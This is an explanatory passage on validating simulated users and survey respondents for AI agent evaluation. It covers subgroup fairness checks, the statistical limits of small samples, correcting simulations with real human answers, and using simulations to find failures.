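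In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (September 2026), Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues proposed stricter rules for simulated survey respondents. Some of the team work at Artificial Societies, a company running a research programme on such respondents. Under the rules, researchers would name the relevant subgroups before looking at any simulated data, compare each with real members and report the worst result alongside the average. To claim that a simulation predicts behaviour, they would need to compare it with what people in each subgroup did, since people often act differently from what they say in surveys. Kutzner and colleagues also warn that models trained to be helpful are poor at imitating people who don't understand something or can't manage a procedure. In a test, a chatbot may fail these users most often.

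Such a check needs enough people. Kutzner and colleagues say that 30 human respondents are too few to support a strong claim about a subgroup in either direction. If a chatbot fails 6 of 30 people, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from about 10% to 37%, so simulated rates of 12% and 35% would both pass the check.

An evaluator with enough people can still miss faults by measuring the wrong thing. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten faults, such as approving broken work, favouring one agent or switching language. Four earlier methods for checking simulators detected at most six of them. The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten, though they chose both the faults and the measures. They then compared six simulators with real sessions from 348 users in 23 languages, and none was best on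 every kind of measure. That averages 15 users per language, too few to validate a simulator separately for most of the languages.

### Correcting a simulation with real answers

An evaluator can use an imperfect simulation if answers from real people reveal its errors. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this on three questions from American surveys, one about diet and two about opinions. They simulated the respondents in four ways, then used 100 human answers and the tuned version of prediction-powered inference to correct the average simulated answer. The table gives the average error over the three questions, as a percentage of the true value.

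| How the researchers simulated respondents | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on earlier answers to the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% |
| Persona based on the person's earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% |
| Demographic details only | 55.6% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuning on other opinion surveys | 86.2% | 3.5% |

Simple substitutes that used no language model, such as random answers to the opinion questions, had an average error of 24.1%, lower than that of any uncorrected simulation.

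The correction gave the simulated answers little weight, averaging about 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 (out of 1) for the three questions. Adding the simulated answers made the 100 human answers as informative as 101 to 114 human answers, depending on the question and the method. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the human answers, which alone would have given a similar estimate.

A correction for the whole population can also leave the estimate for a subgroup wrong. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the diet survey, the error fell in six of seven subgroups, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. They warn that if the human sample contains few members of a minority, the correction may move the minority's estimate towards the majority pattern.

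The shopping tasks show how large this problem could be. The agent's success rate was 50.0% with simulated users and 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English. An evaluator who used only those speakers to correct the simulation would add 0.6 percentage points. The corrected estimate for AAVE speakers would then be 50.6%, but the agent succeeded with them only 39.4% of the time. More simulated conversations would not reveal the error, because they would not show how the agent performs with actual AAVE speakers.

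To correct the estimate for AAVE speakers, the evaluator has to recruit some of them, give the same tasks to simulated users and measure the difference. With 100 speakers doing one task each and a failure rate of 60.6%, the human results alone have a margin of error of ±9.6 points. If the correlation between simulated and real outcomes on the same tasks is 0.3, adding a very large number of simulated conversations reduces the margin to about ±9.1 points, the same reduction as recruiting ten more speakers. That small gain may be worthwhile for a group that is very hard to recruit, but the 100 speakers must still be a fair sample.

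Krsteski and colleagues also studied how to divide 1,000 human answers between training the simulator and correcting it. The error was lowest when they used 20% for fine-tuning and kept the rest for the correction. An evaluator can't use the same answers for both, because a simulator tends to look more accurate than it is on the answers it was trained on.

### Finding failures without estimating a rate

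Simulated users don't have to be representative if the aim is to find failures that could happen. For example, a simulated customer who mixes two languages might cause an agent to cancel the wrong order. The error is worth fixing, regardless of how often it occurs, once a developer has reproduced it and a speaker of both languages has confirmed that someone might write such a message. Konnelly and colleagues point out that simulated conversations can also expose faults in the connections between an agent and its tools, which tests of single answers don't cover.

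An evaluator may want the simulated users to be more varied and more difficult than real ones. But *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (2026) warns that a language model may leave out some kinds of people when it invents personas, so the test would miss the problems those people have. Members of the group being studied can suggest situations that the model overlooks.

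Finding no failures in simulated conversations is weak evidence of safety. If 3,000 independent simulated conversations contain no failure, then by the rule of three the failure rate is below about 0.1% for conversations with that simulator. That limit does not apply to people who write differently from the simulator or bring other problems.

Simulations can also help an evaluator decide what to test with the few people available. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the evaluator picks more of the tasks on which simulated users had trouble, the human results need to be weighted, as with oversampled districts. The other tasks must still have some chance of selection, because they may include failures that only real users encounter.
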